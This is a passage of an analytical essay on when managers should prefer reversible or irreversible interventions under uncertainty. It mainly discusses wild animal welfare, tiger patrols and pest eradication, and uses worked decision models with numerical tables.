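Small tests are attractive here under the assumption that a test gives either a complete answer or none. Developing one more hectare then slightly raises the chance of learning the answer for certain, so even a very small test has some value. If a small test gave only weak evidence, it could destroy a hectare without changing the decision.

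*An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2026) models an investor who gradually gathers evidence about whether a project is good or bad. She can't take out money she has put in, but the more she has invested, the clearer her evidence becomes. A company with a few wind turbines, for example, learns about weather and maintenance costs that outsiders can only guess at.

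Under certain conditions on how fast learning improves with investment, the best strategy is to invest in steps. The investor adds money whenever her belief that the project is good reaches a new high, and stops when it falls back. She starts with less confidence in the project than she would need if investing taught her nothing. In some cases she starts even though she expects to lose money on the first step, because of what she will learn from it.

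One of their illustrations assumes a break-even belief of 50%, a discount rate of 10%, and evidence about three times as clear at full investment as at none. Under their formula, an outsider whose evidence never improved would wait until she was about 74% sure. With learning by doing, she starts earlier but does not complete the investment until she is about 94% sure. By then good evidence arrives quickly, so waiting a little longer is useful, and taking the last step brings no further learning.

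*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) studies investors who, on buying part of a company, immediately see past data that outsiders could not. Where such records exist, a small commitment can be informative without a long trial, but a manager who treats a few more horses doesn't gain access to any.

Small steps do not always provide enough information to be worth taking. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, reviewed calculations of the best harvest policies for fish and wildlife when managers can learn from the results. The best choice in any year was generally either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments reduced the average harvest without making learning much faster. As with the repeated tests, gathering a little information lowered the payoff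 without changing the decision.

Having several similar sites helps. Walters and Holling give the example of ten separate areas under the same management. A new policy would either improve results by 20% or halve them, with no effect beyond the year. If the managers can't learn from the results, they should try the policy only if they put the chance of failure at 2 in 7 or less. If they can learn, they should try it everywhere when the chance of failure is below about 45%, and in fewer areas as the chance rises above that. If bad weather hits all ten areas at once, they should try it in fewer areas and give up sooner, because ten results with a shared error contain less information than ten independent results.

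Walters and Holling suspected that managers would usually do better with larger experiments and cruder monitoring than with the small, precise studies that ecologists tend to prefer. They offered this as a guess and asked for research on the costs. Their guess fits the calculations above, but only for policies that managers can reverse. If every extra site suffers permanent damage, a larger experiment gains statistical power by damaging more of the places it might have protected.

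### Why pilots mislead

So far we have assumed that we know a test's power and false-positive rate. But a pilot, a small trial run before a full programme, can easily seem more reliable than it is. Researchers may know how well they measured an outcome at the trial site but not how closely that outcome matches what will matter later.

A test can be wrong because it measures a proxy, a stand-in for an outcome that is hard to observe. Suppose managers want to improve welfare but measure body condition, which improves in 90% of cases where an intervention helps welfare and in 60% of cases where the intervention harms it, perhaps because the survivors of a harmful treatment have more to eat. Even if the managers measure body condition perfectly, the test has a power of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.6. In the worked example, it would be worth −5 + 0.95 × (63 − 18) = 37.8, which is less than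 the 40 from acting now. The managers would need to find a better proxy or learn how often this one is wrong, because weighing more horses would not help.

Other effects appear only at full scale. A trial that vaccinates ten mares in a herd of 200 may show that the vaccine prevents pregnancy, but the herd will hardly shrink, so the trial can't show whether a smaller herd leaves each horse better fed. Walters and Holling describe the same difficulty for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Several analyses suggested that the river should have far more spawning fish, which could be worth as much as half a billion dollars to the fishing industry. Testing this would require letting the whole stock grow. A local experiment with more fish could not reliably predict the result, because a larger population might do things that a small crowded one does not, such as spreading into marginal habitat.

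A trial can also cover the wrong area. In 1985, managers in the Florida Everglades began releasing water in a more natural pattern, hoping that wading birds would recover. Walters and Holling point out that the birds may have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, most of which lay outside the area the plan affected. At least one species may also have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas. If either was true, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the area would not show why.

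Short trials are especially unreliable when harm is slow to appear. Suppose, in the worked example, that a trial never gives a false alarm about a helpful step, and that the harm from a harmful one appears at a constant rate of 20% a year. The trial uses 5 units however long it runs, and each year of delay again multiplies the result by 0.95. A one-year trial exposes only 18% of harmful steps, and the plan is worth 38.2, less than acting now. A four-year trial exposes 55%, and the plan is worth 41.0. A ten-year trial exposes 86%, but the delay reduces the plan's value to 34.5. Even a trial of the best length gains only about 1 unit over acting now.

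Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program, a $300 million effort that began in 1974, set aside ten years for pilot studies before expanding the methods that worked best. Most of the money in this first phase went into large hatcheries, and staff tagged young fish to track how many survived at sea. The hatcheries did well at first, but survival later collapsed among fish from several of them, especially chinook salmon, and was still low when Walters and Holling wrote.

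The programme's biologists blamed the decline on warm water in the North Pacific. Wild salmon in the same ocean had not declined as consistently, which suggested that the hatcheries were at fault. Supporters of the hatcheries replied that their fish might be more sensitive to warm water than wild fish, for instance because they carried more disease. Comparing the two groups could not settle that argument.

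Walters and Holling argued that to settle the question, the programme would have to open new hatcheries in later years and see whether each went through the same rise and fall. If survival dropped a similar number of years after each opening, whatever the state of the ocean, warm water would be a poor explanation. A few hatcheries that opened in the late 1970s and early 1980s seemed to be declining as the earlier ones had. A proper experiment of this kind would have taken around 25 years.

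## When the costly, irreversible option is the better choice

The argument over Canada's salmon hatcheries would have taken about 25 years to settle, and most agencies have to decide sooner. They can still start a programme, monitor it, and stop if they notice that it is doing harm. The value of being able to stop depends on how long they take to notice the harm.

An illustrative model with invented figures makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose two interventions aim at the same change, and nobody is sure whether the change is good. With probability *p* it brings *b* units of benefit a year, and otherwise it does *h* units of harm a year. The irreversible intervention costs *K* once. The reversible one costs *c* for every year it runs, and managers stop it when they find that it is harmful. The detection rate *d* is the yearly rate at which they find this out. At a rate of 0.5, a harmful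 programme runs for two years on average before anyone notices, and at a rate of 0.02 it runs for 50. With a discount rate of *r*, the two options are worth

Irreversible: *pb*/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r* − *K*

Reversible: *p*(*b* − *c*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*)/(*r* + *d*)

Dividing a yearly amount by *r* gives its present value if it never ends. Dividing by *r* + *d* gives its present value if it could end at any time, so a harmful reversible programme does less harm the sooner managers notice the problem.

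Let *b* and *h* both be 10, *p* 0.7, *r* 0.05, *K* 60 and *c* 5. The irreversible option is worth 140 − 60 − 60 = 20 units whatever the detection rate. The value of the reversible option varies a great deal:

| Detection rate | Average time until managers notice harm | Value of the reversible option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 61.8 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 52.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 40.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 25.0 |
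| 0.04 | 25 years | 20.0 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 5.7 |
| 0 | never | −20.0 |

The two options are equally good when the detection rate is 0.04 per year, which means harm takes 25 years to notice on average. If it takes longer than that, the planner should prefer the irreversible option, even though it has a 30% chance of doing permanent harm.

### How much the ability to stop is worth

Rearranging the formulas shows where the tie comes from. Commitment is better than the reversible option when

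*c*/*r* − *K* > [ (1 − *p*)(*h* + *c*)/*r* ] × [ *d*/(*r* + *d*) ]

The left-hand side is the money that commitment saves. Permanent upkeep costs 100 in present value and the irreversible step costs 60, so the saving is 40. The right-hand side is the value of being able to stop. Its first bracket, 90 in this example, is the expected loss from a harmful programme that nobody stops. Its second bracket is the share of that loss that detection prevents, 91% at a detection rate of 0.5 but only 29% at 0.02.

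A single payment of 60 units is equivalent to paying 3 units a year forever. If upkeep costs less than that, the left-hand side is negative and the reversible option is better, no matter how poor detection is. So the irreversible option can be better only if the reversible one is expensive in the long run.

Commitment also has to be better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. With these figures, that requires *p* to be above 65%, whatever the detection rate. If *p* is 50% and the detection rate is 0.02, the irreversible option loses 60 units and the reversible one loses 57.1, so the planner should do nothing. Poor detection alone therefore never justifies commitment, because it makes the reversible option worse without giving any reason to believe that the change is good.

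The best choice at each combination of prior and detection rate is as follows:

| Detection rate | Do nothing if *p* is below | Use the reversible option if *p* is between | Commit if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 21% and 85% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 38% and 83% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% and 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 60% and 73% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 65% | never | 65% |

When detection is good, the reversible option is the best choice over a wide range of priors. That range narrows as detection gets worse and disappears at a detection rate of about 0.03. Below that rate, the planner should either commit or do nothing. A planner who is more than 87% sure should commit even if managers would notice harm at once, because the saving in upkeep is worth more than protection against an unlikely mistake.

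A prior above 65% has to come from evidence outside the programme, and such evidence is scarce for wild animals. When asked for a human intervention in nature that had gone well, Eckerström Liedholm named the eradication of the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. He thought it was fairly clearly good, but said that wild mammal populations would probably grow as a result, and that the net effect of this growth was hard to establish. Few interventions will have a firmer prior than eradicating such a painful parasite, and even that prior is open to doubt.

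### Treating silence as evidence

The formula for the reversible option assumes that managers who see no harm keep paying for upkeep forever. In practice, several years without visible harm should make them more confident, and they could then switch to the irreversible option.

How much more confident managers should become depends on the detection rate. At a rate of 0.5, five years without a sign of harm raise the probability that the programme is beneficial from 70% to 97%. At 0.02, the same five years raise it only to 72%, because managers would probably have noticed nothing even if the programme were harmful.

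With a detection rate of 0.5, the best plan is to run the reversible programme for between six and seven years and then commit if no harm has appeared. This plan is worth about 80 units, compared with 61.8 for paying upkeep indefinitely and 20 for committing at the start. Even at a rate of 0.04, where paying upkeep indefinitely and committing at the start are worth the same, a trial of about 15 years followed by commitment is worth 26. Committing at the start is best only if the detection rate is below about 0.026, so that harm would go unnoticed for more than about 39 years on average. Being able to switch later therefore considerably weakens the case for committing at the start.

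Trying the reversible method first helps only if its results are a good guide to those of the irreversible one. If a herd does well on a contraceptive vaccine, that provides some evidence about the benefits of having fewer foals, but little about the risks of sterilization surgery.

Managers also have to know how good their monitoring is. Suppose they start at even odds and believe the detection rate is 0.5 when it is really 0.02. After ten quiet years, they will be 99% sure that the programme is beneficial and will want to commit. The correct figure is 55%, below the 65% they need to commit.

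*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) considers a related problem, in which a person can use one project while studying another. In the "bad news" case, a good project never produces any news, so she can never be certain it is good. The longer she studies it without bad news, the less likely she is to learn that it is bad, and eventually she should study the alternative instead. In the model above, with a detection rate of 0.5, the chance of discovering harm falls from 12% in the first year to 1.3% in the sixth. By then, some of the monitoring budget might do more good elsewhere.

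Keller and Rady (2015) also model learning from bad news, using a machine that breaks down at random. Its users do not know at first whether its breakdown rate is high or low. Their example is the lithium-ion battery. After fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. A breakdown is costly, but the users know it has happened. A contraceptive that makes wild horses miserable could do so every year without anyone finding out.

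### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Managers may also stop a beneficial programme because they wrongly believe it is harmful. If the yearly rate of these false alarms is *f*, the benefit term in the reversible formula becomes *p*(*b* − *c*)/(*r* + *f*). At a detection rate of 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 5% a year reduces the value of the reversible option from 61.8 to 26.8 units. At about 7.4% a year, the reversible option is worth no more than the irreversible one, even though managers notice real harm within two years on average.

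Making an alarm more sensitive usually raises both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose a strict standard of evidence gives a detection rate of 0.1 and no false alarms, while a looser one gives a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the prior probability that the intervention helps is 70%, the strict standard is worth 40 units and the looser one 26.8. At even odds, the strict standard is worth 0 and the looser one 11.4. Managers who have more reason to fear harm should therefore be willing to stop on weaker evidence.

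Stopping rules in wildlife management often don't account for such costs. In New Zealand, managers kill possums because they carry bovine tuberculosis, and stop in an area once they are more than 95% sure the disease is gone. According to *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, the managers and the groups they answer to chose this threshold subjectively. They expect the disease to return in up to 5% of the areas they declare free. More recent modelling bases each area's threshold on the costs of surveillance and of resuming control. *Invasive species eradication* also calls it arbitrary to fix the acceptable error rate in advance, but notes that a fixed threshold does make the level of certainty clear to managers.

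If stopping costs 20 units, the value of the reversible option falls from 61.8 to 56.4 at a detection rate of 0.5, and from 5.7 to 4.0 at a rate of 0.02. The reduction is smaller when detection is poor because managers stop later or never. Damage may also continue after the programme ends. If a fifth of the yearly harm continued for ever, the reversible option would be worth 50.9 at the higher detection rate.

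A similar choice arises in medicine between approving a new treatment while trials continue and withholding it until they finish. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that further data are worth less after early approval if that approval is costly to reverse. For example, doctors may already have paid the high initial cost of a treatment whose benefits come later. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* adds the effort of rewriting clinical guidelines and switching patients to another treatment. Both considerations favour withholding the new treatment, but patients then receive an inferior one until the trials finish.

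### Lasting effects, delay and lapsed upkeep

The irreversible option saves money only if its effects last. In the example, it is expected to produce a net benefit of 4 units a year (70% of 10 minus 30% of 10). If its effects fade with a mean lifetime of 60 years, the benefit just covers the cost of 60. If the mean lifetime is 20 years, the planner loses 20 units. The effects of surgery on wild mares may fade in this way, because managers have to keep paying to operate on new mares.

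When effects last, the discount rate matters because it determines how much future upkeep counts. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the value of both options to about 340, even with a detection rate of 0.5. At lower rates, commitment is better. People who value the distant future nearly as much as the present therefore have more reason to pay once, if they are confident enough to act at all. If they can switch later, they still gain from a trial first.

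Losses from delay can also favour committing now. If harm becomes visible only through use, a planner who postpones both options learns nothing, and postponing the irreversible step by five years reduces its present value from 20 to 15.6. The loss is greater if the cost rises during the delay. If a spreading pest makes eradication 10% more expensive each year while the expected benefits stay the same, the cost will reach about 80 after three years and leave no net gain.

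Economists disagree about whether delaying a new technology provides any information about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt technologies such as generative AI gradually if it can learn about their risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that in their model this learning happens whether or not anyone uses the technology. In his own two-period model, society can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

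Suppose that full adoption in Gans's model brings a benefit of 10 units a period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 20. A unit in the second period is worth 0.95 of a unit in the first. With no chance of learning, society should adopt the technology if the probability of harm is below 50%. If society can learn from use and reverse the decision, his payoffs imply that it should adopt fully up to a probability of 66%, because what it learns is worth the risk of one bad period. If it can't reverse the decision, it should adopt fully at once only if the probability is below 34%, and at 50% it should adopt at half scale and expand if no harm appears. In his model, full adoption always reveals by the second period whether the technology is harmful. If the harm could stay hidden even in full use, there would be much less reason to adopt early.

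Finally, the reversible option needs continued funding. If budgets fail at a rate of 5% a year and end the programme whether or not it is beneficial, the reversible option's value falls from 61.8 to 27.5, even with a detection rate of 0.5. At a failure rate of about 8% (an average programme life of less than 13 years), it is worth about as much as the irreversible option. Opponents who deliberately end a beneficial programme have the same effect as a false alarm. A planner who expects budget failures or such opponents may reasonably pay more for an intervention that later managers cannot neglect or cancel.

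### The case for staying reversible

Wild Animal Initiative recommends delaying persistent, hard-to-reverse interventions until people are highly confident that the interventions will do good. It bases this advice on future knowledge, future values and public acceptance, and each can make the reversible option the better choice after all.

People will probably know more about wild animals later than they do now. Eckerström Liedholm argues that information is most valuable when an action's effects are uncertain, research is cheap and there is plenty of time to use the results. He thinks all three are true of wild animal welfare. So few people have studied it that the first well-aimed research should bring large returns, and general progress in ecology would help even without a dedicated programme.

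The model treats the detection rate as fixed, which understates this argument. Suppose the rate is 0.02 for ten years and then rises to 0.5 because researchers have found a good measure of welfare. The reversible option would then be worth 33.6 units instead of 5.7, well above the 20 from committing immediately. It would still be better even if the improvement came as late as 19 years from now. So a planner who can barely detect harm today may still have good reason to keep the ability to stop.

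It is uncertain how soon such an improvement will come. *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?* describes the science of wild animal welfare as at best several decades behind fields such as development economics, and says that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate most interventions. The few they can evaluate with confidence have very limited effects or work only in narrow conditions. That is a reason to fund measurement before funding either kind of intervention. In the example, raising the detection rate from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the value of the best option from 20 to 40, so the planner should be willing to pay up to 20 units for that improvement, and more if a later switch is possible.

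Better data would not correct a moral mistake. Humanity has gradually extended its concern to more groups, and Eckerström Liedholm suggests that people today probably still have blind spots. A later generation might judge an intervention harmful even if it accepted all the measurements. For example, he said in his talk that fertility control would reduce the number of animals, and perhaps total welfare, while probably increasing average welfare. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much it matters that more animals exist. If future people are likely to have a better answer, leaving them able to stop the programme has a value that no trial today could measure.

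The third argument is that the public will probably find reversible interventions easier to accept. Eckerström Liedholm adds that a reversible intervention is better than none, even where a hard-to-reverse one would be better still. With a detection rate of 0.02, for example, commitment is worth 20 units and the reversible option 5.7. If the public would certainly accept the reversible option, proposing commitment is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 29%. If a rejected proposal also did 10 units of damage by turning people against later work, the chance would have to be above 52%. Wild Animal Initiative thinks such hostility could threaten the long-term stability of the whole effort to help wild animals.

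These arguments have exceptions, most of which Eckerström Liedholm raises himself. One is that future people with worse values could undo something good. His example is a generation that stops caring about people of a certain ethnicity and reverses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Somebody could also end a beneficial programme by accident, because most human actions that affect wild animals have other aims. Yearly upkeep would stop if people became much less capable or died out, but at ordinary discount rates the risk of extinction matters little. Even a 19% chance of extinction within a century, or about 0.2% a year, reduces the value of the reversible option only from 61.8 units to 59.0.

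A more important weakness is that his calculation of the value of reversal assumes that someone will notice a bad outcome. In the example, being able to stop is worth 25.7 units at a detection rate of 0.02, but his calculation would give 90, three and a half times as much. This weakens the argument about knowledge wherever better measurement is decades away, but it does not affect the arguments about values and acceptance.

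An audience member at the talk asked whether interventions that need constant upkeep would be better. Eckerström Liedholm agreed there was a strong argument for this, and for starting on a small scale, but thought people could move towards more persistent interventions as they became less uncertain. This is close to running a reversible programme first and committing later, which was the best plan in the model unless detection was very poor.

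### When nobody can give a single probability

All these results depend on *p*, and for many interventions nobody can defend a figure of 70% over 55% or 85%. In *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, Basili (1998) addresses such cases by extending quasi-option value, which is the extra value of waiting to learn. He represents a planner's imprecise beliefs with weights that don't have to sum to 100%. A planner might give a weight of 50% to the intervention being beneficial and 10% to its being harmful, and leave the other 40% unassigned. The probability that it is beneficial then lies anywhere from 50% to 90%. Basili argues that such a planner should add a premium for preservation, which reflects the gain from being able to learn about an irreversible step before taking it.

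With that range of probabilities, the options in the model have the following lowest and highest expected values:

| Option | Lowest value (*p* = 0.5) | Highest value (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | −60 | 100 |
| Reversible, detection rate 0.5 | 36.4 | 87.3 |
| Reversible, detection rate 0.02 | −57.1 | 68.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A cautious planner, who judges each option by its lowest value, should choose the reversible option if detection is good and do nothing if it is poor. An optimist, who judges each option by its highest value, should choose the irreversible option in both cases. Most people are somewhere in between and weigh both values. For them, the irreversible option looks best only if the highest value gets more than 88% of the weight when detection is good, compared with 38% when it is poor.

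Good detection therefore protects the planner from a badly judged prior as well as from a bad intervention. With a detection rate of 0.5, the value of the reversible option varies by only 51 units across the full range of probabilities. With a rate of 0.02, it varies by 126 units, not much less than the 160 for the irreversible option.

Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, applied the idea to an offshore oil lease. A company can develop a field of 50 million barrels at any time in the next 20 years. Developing it now would cost $1,600 million and bring in only about $1,516 million, so the company should wait, but the right to develop later still has value. To represent imprecise beliefs about the oil price, they calculated this value from dealers' selling price for oil and again from dealers' buying price. The results were $38.9 million and $38.5 million, and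 they took the higher figure as the value for an optimistic investor. Their printed inputs seem to give about $90 million and $89 million, but in both cases the two values differ by only around 1%.

This example probably understates how much imprecision matters for wildlife. Dealers trade oil all the time, so their buying and selling prices are close together, while nobody trades the welfare of wild horses. The example also assumes that uncertainty about the price will resolve over time. When outcomes are hard to measure, Basili's premium for preservation should shrink, just as ordinary quasi-option value does. The cautious planner in the table still has a reason to avoid commitment, but it is dislike of the worst case rather than the prospect of learning.

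Imprecision about the detection rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose the prior is firmly 70%, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. The reversible option is then worth between 5.7 and 61.8 units and commitment is worth 20, so a cautious planner who had to choose one permanently would commit. A planner who could switch later would do better to run the reversible programme for five years and then commit if no harm had appeared. This plan is worth 79.2 units if detection is good and 17.9 if it is poor. Compared with committing at once, it could lose only about 2 units and could gain about 59.

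## Managing wildlife that cannot be reliably seen

In Kerinci Seblat National Park in Sumatra, rangers patrol against poachers to protect tigers that they hardly ever see. Patrols waste money in any part of the park where the tigers have already died out, but if the rangers stop too soon, poachers may kill the last few. The rangers can resume patrols at any time, but that won't help once the tigers are gone, so a decision to stop may turn out to be irreversible. Managers have to make that decision without knowing whether any tigers are left.

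In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008) treated the management of hard-to-detect ("cryptic") species as a partially observable decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions over time when the decision-maker can only partly observe the system's true state.

### The tiger model

The model has two states: the local tiger population either survives or has died out. Each year the managers choose to manage (patrol against poachers), survey (look for tigers with camera traps) or stop. They then either see a tiger or don't. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, give these inputs:

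| Action | Cost per year | Chance that a surviving population dies out that year | Chance of seeing tigers if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage | 18.784 | 5.8% | 1% |
| Survey | 10.840 | 10% | 78% |
| Stop | 0 | 10% | 1% |

In the model, a surviving tiger population is worth 175.133 units a year because tigers attract funding, and units received next year count for 95% as much as units received this year. Tigers never return to an area where they have died out, and nobody reports a tiger that isn't there. Managers can't patrol and survey in the same year, a restriction that keeps the model simple. The units appear to be thousands of dollars, since McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues, in *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, put actual spending at about $30,000 a year, a third of it on surveys.

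The 78% chance of detecting at least one tiger rests on an estimate that surveyors have an even chance of detecting a tiger near a survey point. In *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011) assume about 30 female tigers, 500 survey points and visits to 50 of them. If a tiger is near 6% of the points, each visit has a 3% chance of detecting one, and 50 visits have a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, chance of at least one detection. If surveyors had only a 10% chance of detecting a nearby tiger, the figure would fall to 26%. More cameras and longer surveys improve the chance of detection. In Sumatra's Leuser Ecosystem, 34 pairs of cameras took 282 clear images of tigers over about 18 months, according to Nautilus.

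### How belief falls without a sighting

The managers' belief is the probability they give to the tigers still being there. If *b* is this year's belief, *s* the chance that a surviving population lasts the year and *d* the chance of seeing it, then after a year without a sighting the belief becomes

*b*′ = [ *b* × *s* × (1 − *d*) ] ÷ [ 1 − *b* × *s* × *d* ]

Suppose the managers have just seen a tiger, so their belief is 100%. They patrol for a year and see nothing. The chance that the tigers survived unseen is 0.942 × 0.99 = 0.932, and the chance that they died out is 0.058. The new belief is 0.932 ÷ (0.932 + 0.058), or 94%. Repeating the calculation for ten years of patrols and two of surveys gives:

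| Years since the last sighting | Action in the latest year | Belief that tigers survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manage | 94% |
| 5 | Manage | 74% |
| 10 | Manage | 53% |
| 11 | Survey | 17% |
| 12 | Survey | 4% |

During the patrol years, belief that the tigers survive falls mainly because they may have died out. The lack of sightings lowers it very little, because rangers would probably have seen no tigers even if the population were doing well. If the lack of sightings were ignored, belief would still fall to 55% after ten years. The first survey that finds no tigers then lowers belief by 36 percentage points in a single year.

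### Why managing first is better

With these inputs, the best plan is to manage for ten years after the last sighting, then survey for up to two years, and stop if neither survey finds a tiger. If anyone sees a tiger in the meantime, the ten years start again. Under this plan, the managers manage while their belief that tigers are still present is above about 57%, survey while it is between 9% and 57%, and stop when it falls below 9%. Managing for nine years instead of ten would be almost as good.

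The alternatives have these values, starting from a sighting:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Never manage or survey | 1,208 |
| Manage, and stop after one year without a sighting | 1,239 |
| Manage for ever | 1,288 |
| Manage, and stop after five years without a sighting | 1,323 |
| Manage, and stop after 15 years without a sighting | 1,380 |
| Manage for ten years, survey for two, then stop | 1,405 |
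| Know every year whether tigers survive | 1,485 |

Stopping after 15 years is the best plan without surveys. It is worth 172 units more than doing nothing, and the option to survey adds only another 25.

Managing is worth so much because it protects any tigers that remain. A year of patrols costs 18.8 units whether or not there are tigers. If there are, it lowers their chance of extinction by 4.2 percentage points, which is a gain of around 56 units because a surviving population is worth about 1,400. Patrols are therefore worth their cost even if the chance that tigers survive is only about one in three.

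A survey, by contrast, does not protect tigers. It is useful only if it leads managers to stop paying for patrols after the tigers are gone, or keeps them from giving up while tigers remain. Soon after a sighting, it is unlikely to do either. If managers surveyed after just one year without a sighting, the plan would lose about 41 units, more than the cost of two years of patrols.

Chadès and colleagues found that the more threatened a species is, and the more valuable it is relative to the cost of managing it, the more likely managing without surveys is to be the best choice. In a University of Queensland release, *Researchers change focus on threatened species* (2008), their co-author Hugh Possingham applied this to the Tasmanian tiger, which has probably died out. He thought people should have kept preventing baiting and shooting for at least another 20 years before giving up. In the same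 release, Iadine Chadès said that managers who can't find a species at a site after seven or more years should probably give up on that site.

How long to wait depends heavily on the extinction risk, which is hard to estimate. McDonald-Madden and colleagues' 2011 paper uses a curve relating patrol spending to the chance of extinction. At $18,744 a year, the curve gives an annual risk of about 1.4%, although the earlier model uses 5.8% for almost the same spending. With the lower risk, after ten years of patrols without a sighting, managers would still be 87% sure that the tigers were there and would have much less reason to start surveying. The chance of seeing a tiger on patrol matters less. Changing it from 1% to the conference paper's 0.1%, with the extinction risk kept at 5.8%, would leave managers about 55% sure after ten years.

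### Two populations and one budget

McDonald-Madden and colleagues extended the model to two tiger populations that share a budget of $47,723 a year. A survey of one population costs $10,235 of that. Managers aim to keep as many populations as possible alive over 20 years. Without patrols, each population has an 8.8% chance of dying out each year. If managers split the whole budget between the two, the annual risk to each falls to 0.33%.

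With the full budget, the managers should usually patrol both areas, even when they are quite unsure whether tigers survive in either. If they are much less sure that tigers survive in one area than in the other, they should survey that area while patrolling the other. They should abandon an area only when they believe the chance that tigers survive there is below 0.5%.

Cutting the budget by a third, to $31,815, makes patrolling both areas much less effective and raises the risk under a split budget to 2.8% a year. The managers should then patrol both areas only if they have seen tigers in each within the last seven years. Otherwise they should usually patrol the area where tigers are more likely to survive and survey the other, and give up on an area once their belief that it still has tigers falls below 10%. If surveys are less reliable, surveying is worthwhile over a narrower range of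 beliefs. The managers should never survey in the final year, because the results could not improve any later decision.

McDonald-Madden and colleagues compared this plan with one that ignores imperfect detection. Under the second plan, the manager treats a year without a sighting as proof that the tigers have gone, and stops patrolling. The second plan performed up to 90% worse for species that are very hard to detect, and at least 40% worse even when patrols had a 90% chance of seeing tigers.

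The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's scoring, which gives one point for each surviving population each year. At a yearly risk of 8.8%, two abandoned populations should still score a little under half the maximum over 20 years. The chance that both last all 20 years is only 2.5%, so the figure would make more sense as a measure of whether both populations survive to the end.

The comparison is also with an extreme rule, in which the manager gives up after one year without a sighting. In the model with one population, that rule is 12% worse than the best plan, and waiting five years before giving up reduces the loss to 6%. So allowing for imperfect detection is clearly worthwhile, but even a crude allowance may recover a good part of the loss.

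### Declaring an eradication complete

If managers trying to rid an island of an invasive species declare success too early, the survivors can breed and undo the work. The killing is irreversible, but its benefit to the island lasts only if none of the invasive animals are left.

Suppose that before any search the managers give a probability of *a* to the species being absent, and that each search has a chance *d* of finding survivors if there are any. After *n* searches that find nothing, the probability of absence is

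*a* ÷ [ *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)ⁿ ]

With an initial probability of 70%, invented for illustration, the results are:

| Searches that find nothing | Absence, if each search finds survivors 50% of the time | Absence, if each search finds survivors 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% |

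The managers therefore need three or four good searches, or 20 poor ones, to be 95% sure that no animals remain. The formula assumes that every search gives the survivors a fresh chance of being found, which may be wrong if some animals have learned to avoid traps. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases with survivors, all of them avoid traps completely. The probability of absence could then never exceed 0.70 ÷ 0.73, or 96%, however often the managers searched. To be more certain, they would need a different method, such as dogs or cameras.

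Surviving pests become easier to find as they breed. If the chance of finding them starts at 10% and doubles every year, four yearly searches that find nothing raise the probability of absence to 96%. But the pests may spread while managers wait, making a second attempt to remove them more expensive. Waiting doesn't help the tiger managers in the same way, because a threatened population gets harder to detect as it shrinks.

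When to stop searching depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a search costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of finding any survivors, and finding them before they spread saves 600. Another search is worthwhile if the chance of survivors is above 3.3%. If that chance starts at 30%, four searches that find nothing bring it down to 2.6%, and managers should then declare success. A fixed standard, such as the 95% used in New Zealand's tuberculosis programme, would give nearly the same answer here, but it would be too lax if a second attempt were much more expensive.

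The managers can also keep treating an area without first finding out whether the pest is there. In their primer, Chadès and colleagues describe a model by Regan and colleagues (2011) of a weed with microscopic seeds. A farmer who can't see whether any seeds remain can fumigate the soil, grow a crop the weed can't live on, or return the land to pasture. Fumigation works better than the crop but costs more. The best choice depends on how easily the farmer can detect the weed and how likely it is to come back from outside.

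A model of a possible black rat invasion of Barrow Island, Western Australia, produced a result similar to the tiger study's. Acting on an uncertain belief about the rats was often better than spending money to confirm it. Surveillance alone was never the best choice, though surveillance combined with quarantine or control often was.

### Learning which prediction is right

So far the managers have known how their actions affect the animals, but not whether the animals are present. The same method can also be used when those effects are uncertain. In one of the primer's cases, four experts made different predictions about how the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, would respond to four management actions. The managers first gave each expert's model a 25% probability of being right, then updated these probabilities as they saw how the finches responded.

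In a hypothetical example, four experts each start with a 25% probability of being right. One gives the finch population a 60% chance of improving after managers control feral cats, and the other three give it 20%. If the population then improves, the probability that the first expert is right rises to 50%, and the probability for each of the others falls to about 17%. The best action for the finches may be one that also helps show which expert is right, as long as the managers have enough time to use what they learn.

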